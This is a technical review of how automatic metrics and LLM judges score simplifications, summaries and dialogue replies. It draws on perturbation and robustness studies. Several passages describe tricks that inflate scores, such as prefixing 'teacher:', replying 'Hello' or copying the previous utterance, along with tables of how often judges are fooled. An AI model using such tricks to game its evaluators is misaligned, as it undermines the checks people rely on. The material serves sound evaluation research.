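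For Swahili, the values are $a=0.660$, $k=0.480$, $d=-0.080$ and $v=0.175$. The first bracket is $0.396+0.192=0.588$, and the position penalty multiplies it by 0.936. The padding penalty has no effect because $2v-1$ is negative. The result is 0.550, which matches KC's table, and the judge fails, although it would have passed on its accuracy of 0.660 alone.

The padding penalty has no effect in any of the four languages, because it starts only when the judge prefers the padded answer more than half the time. The last column below shows the scores if it started at zero, with a factor of $1-0.7v$:

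| Language | Accuracy | Same verdict in both orders | Position gap | Padded answer preferred | Published score | Score with padding penalty from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.815 | 0.630 | +0.070 | 0.075 | 0.700 | 0.663 |
| Hindi | 0.835 | 0.670 | +0.090 | 0.250 | 0.714 | 0.589 |
| Arabic | 0.770 | 0.640 | −0.040 | 0.175 | 0.695 | 0.610 |
| Swahili | 0.660 | 0.480 | −0.080 | 0.175 | 0.550 | 0.483 |

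Hindi drops from first place to third, and only English still passes, even though the judge's behaviour has not changed. KC's penalty counts a 25% preference for padded answers as harmless, but a user who worries about long-winded text might reasonably disagree.

The separate columns are more informative than the total. In Swahili, swapping the two answers changed the verdict on 52% of pairs, but the position gap is only 0.08. Most of the changes cancelled out, as five gains and five losses would in an accuracy figure, so the judge had no strong preference for one position. KC's text gives a 23-point gap between Hindi and Swahili, but the scores in the table differ by 16.4, and the formula reproduces those scores.

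These results come from one small judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and ten reference answers per language. Applying five kinds of damage at two severities to each answer produces 100 pairs, and showing each pair in both orders produces 200 verdicts. But the ten pairs made from each answer share its subject, length and any original flaws. If three of the ten Swahili answers were too short to damage properly, they would affect 30 of the 100 pairs. KC accepts that the sample is too small for choosing between models.

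## Simplification and summaries: what the metrics notice and miss

A simplifier has to change its input and keep the meaning, and most metrics measure only one of the two. Submitting the source text unchanged, as if a system had produced it, exposes this. A copy keeps every fact but is no easier to read, so it should score below any decent simplification, but BLEU may score it higher. On Marturi and Elwazzan's medical abstracts, the untouched source got about twice the BLEU score of the simplifier's output. BERTScore has the same weakness if a developer has no reference and compares each output with its source, since a copy then gets the highest possible score. Metrics of factual consistency, which check whether the source supports each statement in the output, also score a copy highly, because a text supports itself. SARI works better here because a copy adds and deletes nothing, so it can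 earn points only for the words it kept.

Readability formulas have the opposite fault. The Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level (FKGL) estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

$$\text{FKGL}=0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-15.59$$

To score a simplification, developers can subtract the output's grade from the source's. A copy then gets zero, as it should, but nothing in the formula depends on what the text means. These are the grades for the blood-pressure sentences:

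| Sentence | Syllables | FKGL |
|---|---|---|
| "The drug attenuates blood pressure" (source) | 9 | 7.6 |
| "This medicine reduces blood pressure" (true) | 10 | 10.0 |
| "The drug lowers blood pressure" (true) | 7 | 2.9 |
| "The drug raises blood pressure" (false) | 7 | 2.9 |

The first paraphrase is rated harder to read than the source because "medicine" and "reduces" have three syllables each. The last two sentences get the same grade although one is false, and any other order of the same five words would also get that grade.

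### Plain-language summaries

Alva-Manchego, Scarton and Specia (2021) found in *The (Un)Suitability of Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Text Simplification* that agreement between simplification metrics and human judgments depended on how simple the outputs were, what kind of system produced them and which references the metric used.

*APPLS* (Guo, August and colleagues, 2024) applied perturbation tests to plain-language summaries of scientific papers. Guo and colleagues held that a summary should be informative, simple, coherent and faithful, and they altered texts from two datasets to target one criterion at a time. Deleting sentences made a text less informative, reordering them damaged coherence, and swapping numbers or negating statements damaged faithfulness. To test simplicity, they used a language model to replace sentences with simpler ones, which a good metric should register as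 an improvement. Some of the 14 metrics they tested responded to particular criteria, but none responded to all four. They advised developers to use several metrics together.

*Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) later compared the metrics with human judgments of newer outputs, from a shared competition in which teams rewrote medical abstracts for the public. The organisers had four hand-written references for every source sentence, far more than most developers can collect. Metrics based on n-grams still correlated poorly with people's judgments of simplicity and accuracy, and the two designed for simplification, SARI and SAMSA, did worst. SARI can therefore give a low score to an unchanged copy of the source and still fail to rank real simplifications, probably because a sentence has many good plain-language versions and four references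 cover few of them.

Readability formulas did no better. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) found that most of eight such formulas, including FKGL, correlated poorly with human judgments of a summary's readability. The best language model reached a correlation of 0.56, which is higher but still leaves a lot of disagreement with those judgments.

Plain-language writers also add material. A summary of a blood-pressure trial may explain what blood pressure is, which the abstract will not do. In the benchmark behind *PlainQAFact* (2025), human annotators labelled 44% of the sentences as explanations of this kind. AlignScore, a consistency metric that was competitive on plain-language summaries in general, did worse on 392 summaries that consisted only of explanations. On those summaries, the paper's own metric, which retrieves background documents before it checks a sentence, beat a Llama 3.1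 judge by 16.3 points of AUC-ROC, a measure of how often a correct text outscores an incorrect one. A consistency metric that checks only against the source can therefore penalise a good simplification for adding an explanation, a penalty that a copy of the source avoids.

### Model size as an answer key

Human ratings of simplifications are themselves unreliable. Liu, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings*, found two faults in three popular collections. First, many of the outputs were unrepresentative of what systems now write. Some were ungrammatical in ways that current models rarely are, and others nearly copied their source. One simplification of a long sentence about the Orion spacecraft only replaced "thus" with "so". Second, the raters disagreed with each other. The intraclass correlation in the table below estimates how much of the variation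 in ratings comes from the texts rather than the raters, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Benchmark and criterion | Human raters | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Newsela-Likert, fluency | 0.153 | 0.672 |
| Newsela-Likert, meaning | 0.213 | 0.650 |
| Newsela-Likert, simplicity | 0.054 | 0.640 |
| SimpEval2022, overall | 0.228 | 0.320 |
| SynthSimpliEval, overall | 0.671 | 0.619 |

In response, Liu and colleagues built the SynthSimpliEval benchmark. They took 60 difficult sentences from SimpEval2022 and had Qwen 2.5 72B write 200 more in the style of technical reports. Four Llama 3 models, with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, simplified each of the 260 sentences for primary-school children, which gave 1,040 outputs. The team assumed that larger models write better simplifications, and used model size in place of a human rating for each output. A good metric should then rank the four versions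 of a sentence by model size.

Three language-processing experts rated 80 of the outputs to check the assumption. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.759 with model size, and they agreed with one another far better than earlier raters had. Some of that agreement probably comes from the material, because the agreement coefficient rises when texts differ more in quality, and the outputs of a 1-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model differ a great deal. The LLM judges' agreement doesn't show that the new benchmark is better, because they agreed just as well on Newsela-Likert.

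None of the four existing metrics tracked model size well. FKGL and SLE, a fine-tuned language model that estimates how simple a text is, gave larger models lower scores. BERTScore and LENS, a neural network trained on human ratings of simplifications, rose slightly with size, but each metric's averages for the four models were almost the same. All seven LLM judges, which ranged from Gemma 2 27B to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o (all since superseded), gave larger models higher scores. The average of the seven judges tracked size better than any single judge.

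One published example suggests why FKGL ranked the models in reverse order. The source says that advanced payment systems in chemical plants require strong cybersecurity. The smallest model wrote that "using advanced payment systems in factories helps keep the important things safe", which presents the source of the risk as a protection, and added a second short sentence. The largest model kept the meaning in one sentence of 34 words. By a hand count, the FKGL grade is 22.1 for the source, 8.5 for the small model's version and 13.6 for the large model's. FKGL therefore rates the wrong version as about five school years easier to read. The prompt allowed longer text if it was easier to understand, but a formula that counts words per sentence can't account for that.

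The comparison was not entirely fair to the older metrics, however. LENS takes a source, an output and a reference. SynthSimpliEval has no references, so Liu and colleagues gave LENS the output as its own reference, which meant the reference could not show how far the output was from a good answer. They left out SARI for the same reason. The experiment therefore shows that LLM judges beat a few metrics when no reference is available, which is common but not what LENS and SARI were designed for. Given SARI's results in the PLABA track, including it might not have changed the ranking.

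Size is also only a stand-in for quality. The four models come from three releases (Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3), so they differ in training as well as in size. A larger model can also do worse on a single sentence. In the chemical-plant example, the 8-billion model dropped the payments and wrote about "using computers", while the 3-billion model at least mentioned the payments. A metric could also score well by detecting something else that changes with size, such as length or a habitual phrasing. The experts' own ratings reached only 0.759, so an evaluator that agreed with them completely would score about 0.759 rather than 1. Qwen 2.5 72B, which scored 0.626 as a judge, was therefore closer to human performance than it would seem if 1 were the benchmark.

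Liu and colleagues used Qwen to test how much the judging prompt mattered. With several graded examples and a request for a rationale, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.626 with model size. With a single example, the correlation fell to 0.335 because the judge gave most outputs a 4 out of 5. Without the rationale it was 0.648, slightly higher than with the paper's recommended prompt. But the rationale made the judge stricter, lowering the 70-billion-parameter model's average from nearly perfect to 4.52, which leaves room to recognise a better system. Temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, mattered less. As the team raised it from 0.1, the correlation fell from 0.626 to 0.622, 0.615 and finally 0.581.

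The recommended prompt also instructs the judge to give an identical copy about 3 out of 5, or 4 if the source is already simple, and to give an output that loses the meaning a 2. This ranks copies below good simplifications and above misleading ones, which seems sensible for medical text. But a system that copies everything would get a respectable average, and readers could not tell from the average that it had simplified nothing.

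Liu and colleagues also trained a small network to imitate Qwen's scores, using the 1- and 8-billion-parameter models' simplifications of 400 other sentences. Its scores had a correlation of 0.22 with model size, higher than any existing metric's, but this mostly reflects how weakly the existing metrics correlated with size. The network had also been trained on output from two of the four models it later ranked, so it may have learned their styles.

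### Five tests on scientific summaries

Ranking by model size reveals whether a metric follows quality in general. It can't reveal which faults the metric misses. Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, used perturbations for that purpose. They wanted to know whether metrics can tell if a summary gives a particular reader what that reader needs, and they took 50 documents from each of four collections: abstracts from arXiv and PubMed, one-sentence summaries of computer science papers (SciTLDR), and summaries that editors of the journal *eLife* wrote for the public. They ran five tests on the reference summaries:

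- They appended up to five sentences from unrelated documents, one at a time. The score should fall.
- They started from an empty text and put back the summary's own sentences one by one. The score should rise.
- A language model made the summary about 50% longer without adding information. The score should stay the same.
- The model made it about 50% shorter without losing information. The score should again stay the same.
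- The model rewrote it for a student, a journalist or an expert. The score should fall, because the summary no longer suits its original reader.

Two judge models, Llama-3.3-70B (which had also written the altered versions) and the smaller Prometheus-7B, scored each text on several criteria. Both were well behind the strongest models by 2026. The table gives the rank correlation between the step and the average score, except for the two length tests, where it shows whether the score stayed within 5% of the original. A dash means the paper reports no correlation.

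| Metric | Unrelated sentences (should fall) | Own sentences restored (should rise) | Within 5% when lengthened / shortened | New audience (should fall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | −1.00 | −0.63 | no / no | −0.40 |
| BLEU | −1.00 | −0.64 | no / no | −0.20 |
| BERTScore | – | – | no / no | −0.40 |
| BLANC | – | −0.31 | yes / yes | 0.80 |
| SummaQA | – | – | yes / yes | – |
| Llama, relevance | −0.10 | 0.42 | yes / yes | – |
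| Llama, coherence | −0.58 | 0.58 | no / yes | 0.77 |
| Llama, informativeness | 0.85 | 0.42 | no / no | 0.32 |
| Llama, FActScore | −0.60 | 0.38 | no / no | 0.40 |
| Prometheus, relevance | −0.56 | −0.20 | yes / no | −0.21 |
| Prometheus, coherence | −0.12 | −0.01 | no / no | 0.40 |
| Prometheus, informativeness | 0.75 | −0.11 | no / no | 0.80 |
| Prometheus, FActScore | −0.40 | −0.36 | no / no | 1.00 |

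BLANC and SummaQA compare a summary with its source document instead of a reference summary. FActScore breaks the summary into individual claims and has a language model check each one against the source.

The most worrying result, in the first column, is that both judges' scores for informativeness went up when Cachola and colleagues added sentences from unrelated papers. The judges had to rate how useful the summary was to a specific reader described in the prompt, and sentences about another study can't have made it more useful. Word-overlap metrics handled this test easily because every unrelated sentence lowers precision.

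Cachola and colleagues conclude that the metrics recommended as more content-aware than ROUGE are the least reliable at detecting off-topic material. Their second statistic, how often the score moved in the expected direction from one step to the next, contradicts this for BERTScore, which fell at all five steps. The paper counts BERTScore as a failure only because its rank correlation is missing. A correlation is undefined when the scores are all equal or one of them is missing, and BERTScore's scores were not all equal, since they fell at every step.

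The pass marks are lenient for some tests and too strict for others. When a test had an expected direction, a metric passed if its correlation was at least 0.4 in that direction. Random scores would reach this about one time in five on the unrelated-sentence test, which has six texts, and three times in eight on the audience test, which has four. The three audiences also have no natural order, so the correlation depends partly on which one the researchers listed first. Requiring at least half the steps to go in the right direction instead would let random scores pass half the time.

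For the length tests, a metric passed if its correlation was between −0.2 and 0.2. But each test has only two texts, the original and one rewrite, and two different scores always give a correlation of 1 or −1, so even a drop from 0.900 to 0.899 would fail. The 5% band is a better measure. BLANC, for example, fails both tests on correlation but passes both on the band. SummaQA, SUPERT (another metric that needs no reference) and the Llama judge's scores for relevance and consistency also stayed within the band. SummaQA's result means little, though, because its scores never moved in the right direction on the other tests.

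ROUGE and BERTScore moved outside the band both when the summary got longer and when it got shorter. The paper interprets this as sensitivity to length. But if the reference was the unaltered summary, the starting score came from comparing a text with itself, and any rewording would have lowered it. Separating the effect of length from that of rewording would have required a rewrite of the same length.

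### Do partial summaries really beat complete ones?

In the study's test that restored a summary's own sentences, ROUGE, BLEU and other word-overlap metrics had correlations between −0.56 and −0.64, so they appeared to score partial summaries higher than complete ones. Cachola and colleagues suggest length normalisation is the likely cause, because it favours short texts that overlap with the reference.

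That explanation doesn't work if the reference was the complete summary. Every word of a partial summary then occurs in the reference, so precision is always 1 and only recall, $r$, changes. The F1 score is

$$F_1=\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

which is 0.40 with a quarter of the words, 0.67 with half and 1 with all of them. It can only rise. BLEU's brevity penalty works in the same direction.

The averaging is a more plausible cause. A SciTLDR summary has one sentence, so it is complete and has a perfect score at the first step. If it then drops out of the average while longer summaries remain, the average can fall even though no summary's score has fallen. The metrics may also have used a different reference from the summary that the team was taking apart. Either way, the result is not good evidence that ROUGE gives incomplete summaries higher scores. A developer could settle this for a given set-up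 by plotting each summary's scores separately.

The paper calls the Llama judge the one bright spot on this test because its scores correlated with completeness at 0.42 to 0.58. This is less impressive given how rarely the scores rose. Relevance, consistency and informativeness rose at only 7% of the steps, and coherence, fluency and the overall score at 13%. These percentages fit a series of 15 steps, where they would be one step and two steps. Over such a series, a score that rises once, from the empty text to the first sentence, and then stays flat has a correlation of exactly 0.42 with completeness. A score that rises at the first two steps and then stays flat has a correlation of 0.58. The judge could apparently distinguish a summary from an empty text, but gave little or no credit for anything after the second sentence.

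Cachola and colleagues also asked 20 volunteers, including researchers, nurses and students, to choose between summaries written in answer to their own questions. Over 420 comparisons, no metric agreed with the readers much better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from −0.179 to 0.173, where 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement. The design worked against the metrics in two ways. With no reference summaries, ROUGE and BERTScore compared each text with the titles of the retrieved papers. The LLM judge, Llama-3.3-70B, judged texts that it or DeepSeek-V3.1 had written, and the readers clearly preferred DeepSeek's. If the judge favoured its own texts, as LLM judges often do, its agreement with the readers would have been lower.

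### Factual consistency in long documents

People who simplify court judgments or long medical reports usually care most about consistency with the source. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested six reference-free metrics on 260 summaries of science fiction stories, 351 summaries of European Court of Human Rights judgments and 100 summaries that each drew on several computer science papers. GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways meant to preserve its facts, so the scores should not have changed.

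Most of these metrics can't read a whole document at once. For each summary sentence $s$, the researchers therefore found the most similar sentences in the source, extended each into an excerpt $d_k$ by including its neighbours, and kept the best score:

$$\text{score}(s)=\max_{k}\,M(s,d_k)$$

Here $M$ is the metric. The score of a summary is the average over its sentences. The legal summaries gave these results:

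| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Made more concise | Negated | Unrelated source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

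Paraphrasing lowered AlignScore and SummaC-Conv scores by more than a quarter. Scores from UniEval and from MiniCheck, a language model trained to decide whether a text supports a claim, hardly changed. The same metrics were steadier on fiction and on scientific papers. GPT-4o's paraphrasing lowered AlignScore from 0.18 to 0.16 on the stories and from 0.21 to 0.20 on the papers.

The last column shows the copying problem again. When GPT-4o inserted a source sentence unrelated to the summary's main points, five of the six scores went up. The added sentence is true, so a metric that measures only factual consistency makes no error here. But a system trained on such a score could raise it by pasting in source text, which a simplifier should especially avoid.

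Negation caused by far the largest drops, and Mujahid and colleagues count them as a weakness of MiniCheck and UniEval. The rewrites were supposed to be logically equivalent to the originals, as "not inexpensive" is roughly equivalent to "expensive", but many were not. One original said that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics, and the rewrite said they "do not learn from observations of fluid dynamics". An automatic check flagged between 54% and 68% of the sentences in the negated summaries as contradicting the originals, compared with at most 5.2% for the other six kinds of rewrite. Mujahid and colleagues reply that the check reads single sentences and can misjudge a negation that makes sense in the whole summary, and they acknowledge that no person verified the rewrites. But in their neural network example, a reader of the full text would still find the claim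 reversed.

If many of the negated summaries really were false, their scores should have fallen, and the ranking of the metrics reverses. MiniCheck and UniEval held steady under paraphrase and dropped by 40% or more under negation on all three datasets. On the negated stories, AlignScore rose from 0.18 to 0.20 and SummaC-Conv fell from 0.23 to 0.22. On this evidence, someone choosing a consistency metric should prefer MiniCheck and UniEval, which the paper faults for their response to negation, after checking a few reversed sentences by hand.

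Excerpt length also had a large effect. On the legal summaries, AlignScore gave the same unaltered texts an average of 0.36 with no neighbouring sentences, 0.52 with one on each side and 0.64 with two. That range of 0.28 is twice the drop caused by paraphrasing, so AlignScore results from different excerpt lengths can't be compared.

### Indian languages

Almost all of this evidence is in English. Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization*, tested 29 metrics in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Gujarati, Tamil and Telugu. Two native speakers of each language rated machine-written summaries and translations from 1 to 5. After the team removed items on which the two disagreed strongly, 2,571 summaries and 2,604 translations remained. These are the correlations with the human ratings on single texts:

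| Metric | Summaries: faithfulness | Summaries: coverage | Summaries: coherence | Translations: adequacy | Translations: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2, recall | 0.258 | 0.279 | 0.141 | 0.189 | 0.246 |
| BERTScore | 0.208 | 0.251 | 0.119 | 0.244 | 0.310 |
| COMET | 0.214 | 0.251 | 0.204 | 0.267 | 0.339 |
| GPT-4.1, English prompt | 0.263 | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.274 | 0.354 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.251 | 0.277 | 0.233 | 0.311 | 0.379 |

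Among the metrics that covered both tasks, DeepSeek-V3 had the highest average correlation with human ratings, 0.290, and Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that LLM judges agree best with people. But all the correlations are low, and one of 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the ratings. The LLM judges were better mainly at rating the coherence of summaries. On faithfulness and coverage, they were no better than counting shared word pairs. The comparison somewhat favours ROUGE and BERTScore, because Kulkarni and colleagues used the same ratings to pick the best of 48 versions of ROUGE and the best of 144 versions of BERTScore.

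A few extreme texts can distort such correlations. When the team removed them, the correlation for faithfulness rose from 0.048 to 0.086 for LASER, an embedding metric, and fell from 0.074 to 0.051 for SacreBLEU, a standardised version of BLEU. ROUGE-2 stayed at 0.258. The weaker metrics' correlations are so small that their order means little.

The perturbation tests were more careful than most. GPT-4.1 paraphrased human-written summaries, and two native speakers had to approve each paraphrase. Programs then swapped names, changed numbers, negated verbs, shuffled words or sentences, removed a sentence or added an off-topic one. The main results are for COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations. Paraphrases and synonyms hardly changed its score. Shuffling words lowered it most in translations, and removing a sentence lowered it most in summaries.

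Negation lowered COMET's score sharply in Tamil and Telugu but had little effect in the other four languages. Kulkarni and colleagues describe the scores in those four as stable, but this stability is a fault because negation reverses the meaning. They also call Gujarati the most resilient language overall and Hindi the most vulnerable. Most of the changes in that comparison made the text worse, so resilience there is also a fault. Developers can't assume that a metric sensitive to errors in one language will catch them in another, even a related one.

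### What to run first

Anyone scoring simplifications should first test the metric on unchanged copies of the source, because this needs no rewriting and no second model. The test uses 20 or 30 hard-to-read passages, each with a simplification that a knowledgeable reader has approved. The metric scores each approved version and the original passage as if both were outputs. If the original scores at least as high as the approved version more than once or twice, the metric can't be trusted to rank simplifiers, whatever its published correlation with human ratings. The test excludes passages that are already simple, since a good simplifier would leave those unchanged.

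The next step is to reverse one finding in each approved version, changing as few words as possible, and to have someone confirm that the result is false. FKGL is no use for this test because its formula ignores meaning, though it can still describe sentence length. Scoring a second faithful simplification of each passage, by a different writer, shows how much two good versions usually differ. Reversing a finding should lower the score by clearly more than that. If the summaries are for patients, it is also worth adding one correct explanation that the source lacks, such as what blood pressure is, and checking that the score doesn't fall.

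## Dialogue: metrics that agree with people and still prefer bad replies

Two good replies in a conversation may share no words, whereas two good summaries of the same document usually share some. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe et al., 2016) gives an example in which someone suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." If a system answers "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", the reply is reasonable, but its BLEU score is zero.

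The same study compared nine reference-based metrics with human ratings of replies from several systems. On casual Twitter conversations, the best metric, a version of BLEU that counts runs of one and two words, had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the ratings. On technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, no metric's correlation was distinguishable from zero. The average ratings from two random halves of the human judges had a rank correlation of about 0.95, so noisy ratings don't explain the low correlations.

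Newer embeddings did not solve the problem. Hicke, Masand and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the efficacy of large language models in generating accurate teacher responses*, describe an English lesson in which the student must give the opposite of "plugged in". The reference is "plugged out". BERTScore gave 0.91 to the wrong answer "plugged in" and 0.90 to the correct answer "disconnected". More references would help, but nobody can list every good reply to an open question. Developers therefore turned to reference-free metrics, which score a reply using only the conversation before it.

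### An early warning

ADEM, a neural network from *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017), used a reference reply, as BLEU does, but learned from human ratings to predict a score from 1 to 5. It agreed with people much better than BLEU did. *Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) found that ADEM's scores stayed close to 2.75 almost regardless of the reply. Human replies averaged 2.75, and so did the same replies with their words in reverse order. Repeating the conversation back as the reply earned 3.03. The stock reply "fantastic! how are you?" scored higher than the human reply in 87% of conversations. The 2017 paper had already reported that ADEM's predictions fell too close to the average, and attributed this to training with squared error, which penalises a wrong extreme score heavily.

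### DialogRPT and UniEval

DialogRPT is a set of five neural networks trained on Reddit discussions. Three predict a reply's popularity, judged by whether it will get upvotes, attract many direct replies or start a long discussion. The fourth estimates whether the reply belongs to this conversation or to a random one, and the fifth whether a person wrote it. A weighted combination gives the overall score.

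UniEval, from Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, turns each criterion into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is this an understandable response in the dialogue?" Its score is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No":

$$s=\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

Zhong and colleagues trained UniEval without human ratings. They used human-written texts as good examples and made bad ones by applying rules to damage copies of them. For summaries, they damaged fluency by repeating, deleting or shuffling a stretch of words. UniEval's training was therefore similar to a perturbation test. On Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations in which the speakers draw on given facts, its average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.577, compared with 0.273 for BERTScore.

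A 2023 competition showed that adding a speaker label to replies could raise their DialogRPT scores. Eight teams generated replies for an AI language teacher, and the organisers ranked the submissions by BERTScore and DialogRPT. Hicke's team submitted the same GPT-4 replies with and without "teacher:" in front of each. Tack, Kochmar and colleagues (2023), in *The BEA 2023 Shared Task on Generating AI Teacher Responses*, report that the prefix raised DialogRPT's predicted chance of upvotes from 0.40 to 0.52, the highest in the competition. The real teachers' replies scored 0.37. The prefixed version came third overall and the plain one sixth, and only the top three went on to human evaluation. Another team found that answering "Hello" to everything gave the best score on the upvote measure.

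Hicke and colleagues also trained a small model to maximise an equal mix of BERTScore and DialogRPT's upvote score. Its BERTScore fell from 0.89 on the validation data to 0.66 on the test set, and its upvote score fell from 0.71 to 0.34. This looks more like ordinary overfitting than the metric hacking they suggest, because a trick such as the "teacher:" prefix should work on new conversations too.

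### Twenty ways to spoil a reply

Vasselli's team had won that competition with a system that used DialogRPT to choose among candidate replies. Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, then turned such weaknesses into a benchmark. It uses subsets of Topical-Chat and of DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. People had rated replies from both, so the team could compute Kendall's τ between each metric's scores and the human ratings. They also measured the misranking rate, using altered replies of four kinds:

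- A speaker tag, such as "teacher:", in front of the human reply.
- A static reply used in every conversation, such as "I don't know".
- An ungrammatical reply, such as the human reply with its words in reverse order.
- Repeated context, such as a copy of the previous speaker's last utterance.

The metrics were DialogRPT, UniEval and PromptEval, the team's name for an LLM judge that grades a reply on several criteria.

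*Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue System Metrics* (Vasselli and Watanabe, March 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports the result for each of 20 altered replies on 100 DailyDialog conversations. The table gives ten of these replies. Each figure is the share of conversations in which the altered reply scored at least as high as the human one, so lower is better. The GPT models date from November 2023.

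| Altered reply | DialogRPT | UniEval | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "teacher:" in front | 99% | 7% | 38% | 17% |
| "agent:" in front | 99% | 8% | 55% | 67% |
| "user:" in front | 100% | 7% | 75% | 67% |
| "Hello" | 16% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" | 49% | 12% | 19% | 3% |
| Punctuation removed | 38% | 12% | 48% | 32% |
| Only the nouns kept | 18% | 3% | 23% | 4% |
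| Words jumbled | 80% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Previous utterance copied | 19% | 67% | 60% | 1% |
| Previous utterance placed before the reply | 66% | 85% | 78% | 8% |

GPT-4's scores agreed best with people's ratings, with a τ of 0.548 for overall quality. UniEval's τ was 0.347, but it handled speaker tags much better. DialogRPT's scores had almost no agreement with the overall ratings.

### Equal agreement, unequal robustness

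The Topical-Chat results in the 2025 paper are the clearest case for running both tests. UniEval had a τ of 0.487 with human ratings, and GPT-3.5, which wrote its grades directly, had 0.473. Without ties, both would order about 74% of reply pairs as people do. Yet UniEval misranked 1% of the altered replies and GPT-3.5 misranked 14%.

Part of that gap may come from the scoring rule. Vasselli and Watanabe counted a tie as a misranking, because a system that keeps the highest-scoring reply might then keep the altered one. Most of their figures for the GPT models reappear in the 2025 paper's appendix, so the rule evidently carried over. (The 2025 paper's text describes the rate as the reverse of what its table shows, but the match with the 2024 figures shows that a high number is bad.) UniEval's score is a ratio of probabilities and almost never ties, whereas an LLM judge that grades in whole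 numbers often does. The 13-point gap therefore combines cases where GPT-3.5 preferred the altered reply with cases where it scored the two replies equally, and these call for different remedies.

UniEval misranked 4% of the replies that repeated the context on Topical-Chat, the source of its training data, and 76% on DailyDialog. Vasselli and Watanabe suggest that the high figure comes from how relevance metrics are usually trained, which is to tell a conversation's real reply from a reply taken from another conversation. The real reply tends to resemble the previous utterance more, so the metric learns to reward resemblance and gives a high score to a copy of that utterance.

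This explains why copying works, but not why it worked so much better on one dataset. The change of data may be the reason, but the metric changed too. DailyDialog has no given facts, so in the 2024 version the researchers dropped UniEval's question about using them, rewrote its question about content and set new weights for the remaining scores. These changes raised its τ on DailyDialog from 0.198 to 0.347. The gap between 4% and 76% is a good reason to retest a trained metric on each new kind of conversation, but it can't show how much of the failure came from the data and how much from the adjustments.

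A developer can prompt an LLM judge to penalize specific faults. *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026) tells its GPT-4o judge to lower the score of any reply that repeats itself or contains filler. A reply that copies the other speaker doesn't strictly repeat itself, so a developer using such a prompt should still test how the judge scores copied replies.

### Is a tagged reply worse?

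A copied utterance or a jumbled sentence is plainly worse than the original reply, but a speaker tag such as "teacher:" leaves the advice after it as good as before. A user would take the tag for a formatting mistake. The 2025 prompt already labelled the reply with a speaker's name, "Bob:", so a tagged reply had two labels. This is odd, but a judge grading content, grammar and relevance could reasonably give the tagged and untagged replies the same marks.

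The wording of the tag matters too. GPT-4 penalised "teacher:" far more reliably than "user:", even though "user:" may suggest that the system is speaking for the other person, which is a real fault, and "teacher:" doesn't suggest this in an everyday conversation. Vasselli and Watanabe suspect that the GPT models treated a tag as a change of speaker.

For a tag like "teacher:", a tie is defensible, but a win for the tagged reply is not. The published rate for the LLM judges counts both. DialogRPT's scores rarely tie, however, so a rate of 99% or 100% means that it nearly always scored the tagged replies higher.

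Removing punctuation raises a similar doubt. In the 2019 study by Sai and colleagues, people rated 150 replies without punctuation at 4.83 out of 5 on average. GPT-4's rate on such replies is 32%, by far its highest for any type of ungrammatical reply, and excluding them lowers its average for the group from 8% to 4%. People gave replies reduced to nouns, pronouns and verbs an average of only 2.78, so accepting those is a more serious error.

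### Weighting scores by probability

The third result is about how to read a score from an LLM judge. Before a model writes a grade, it computes a probability for each possible one. Direct scoring keeps only the grade it writes. Probability weighting takes the average over all the grades:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{g=1}^{5} g\,P(g)$$

Suppose a judge gives the human reply a 70% chance of a 4 and a 30% chance of a 5, and gives the tagged reply 80% and 20%. If the judge writes the more likely grade, both replies get a 4, and the tie counts as a misranking. If the grades are instead averaged by probability, the scores are 4.3 and 4.2, so the human reply ranks higher.

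On DailyDialog, weighting cut the misranking rate of a GPT-4-class judge from 10% to 3%, while its agreement with people fell slightly. For speaker tags, the rate fell from 27% to 3%. The overall rate is consistent with a plain average of the four groups. If it is one, 6 of the 7 points of improvement come from speaker tags, the alteration whose harm is most debatable.

Breaking ties could account for much of this drop, but not all of it. Suppose all of the 27% were ties, and weighting broke each one at random and left the other verdicts unchanged. Half of the ties would still go to the tagged reply, for a rate of 13.5%. The observed rate was 3%, so at least 10 of the 24 points must come from a real preference for the untagged reply. The judge's probabilities already contained that preference, but rounding to a whole number had hidden it.

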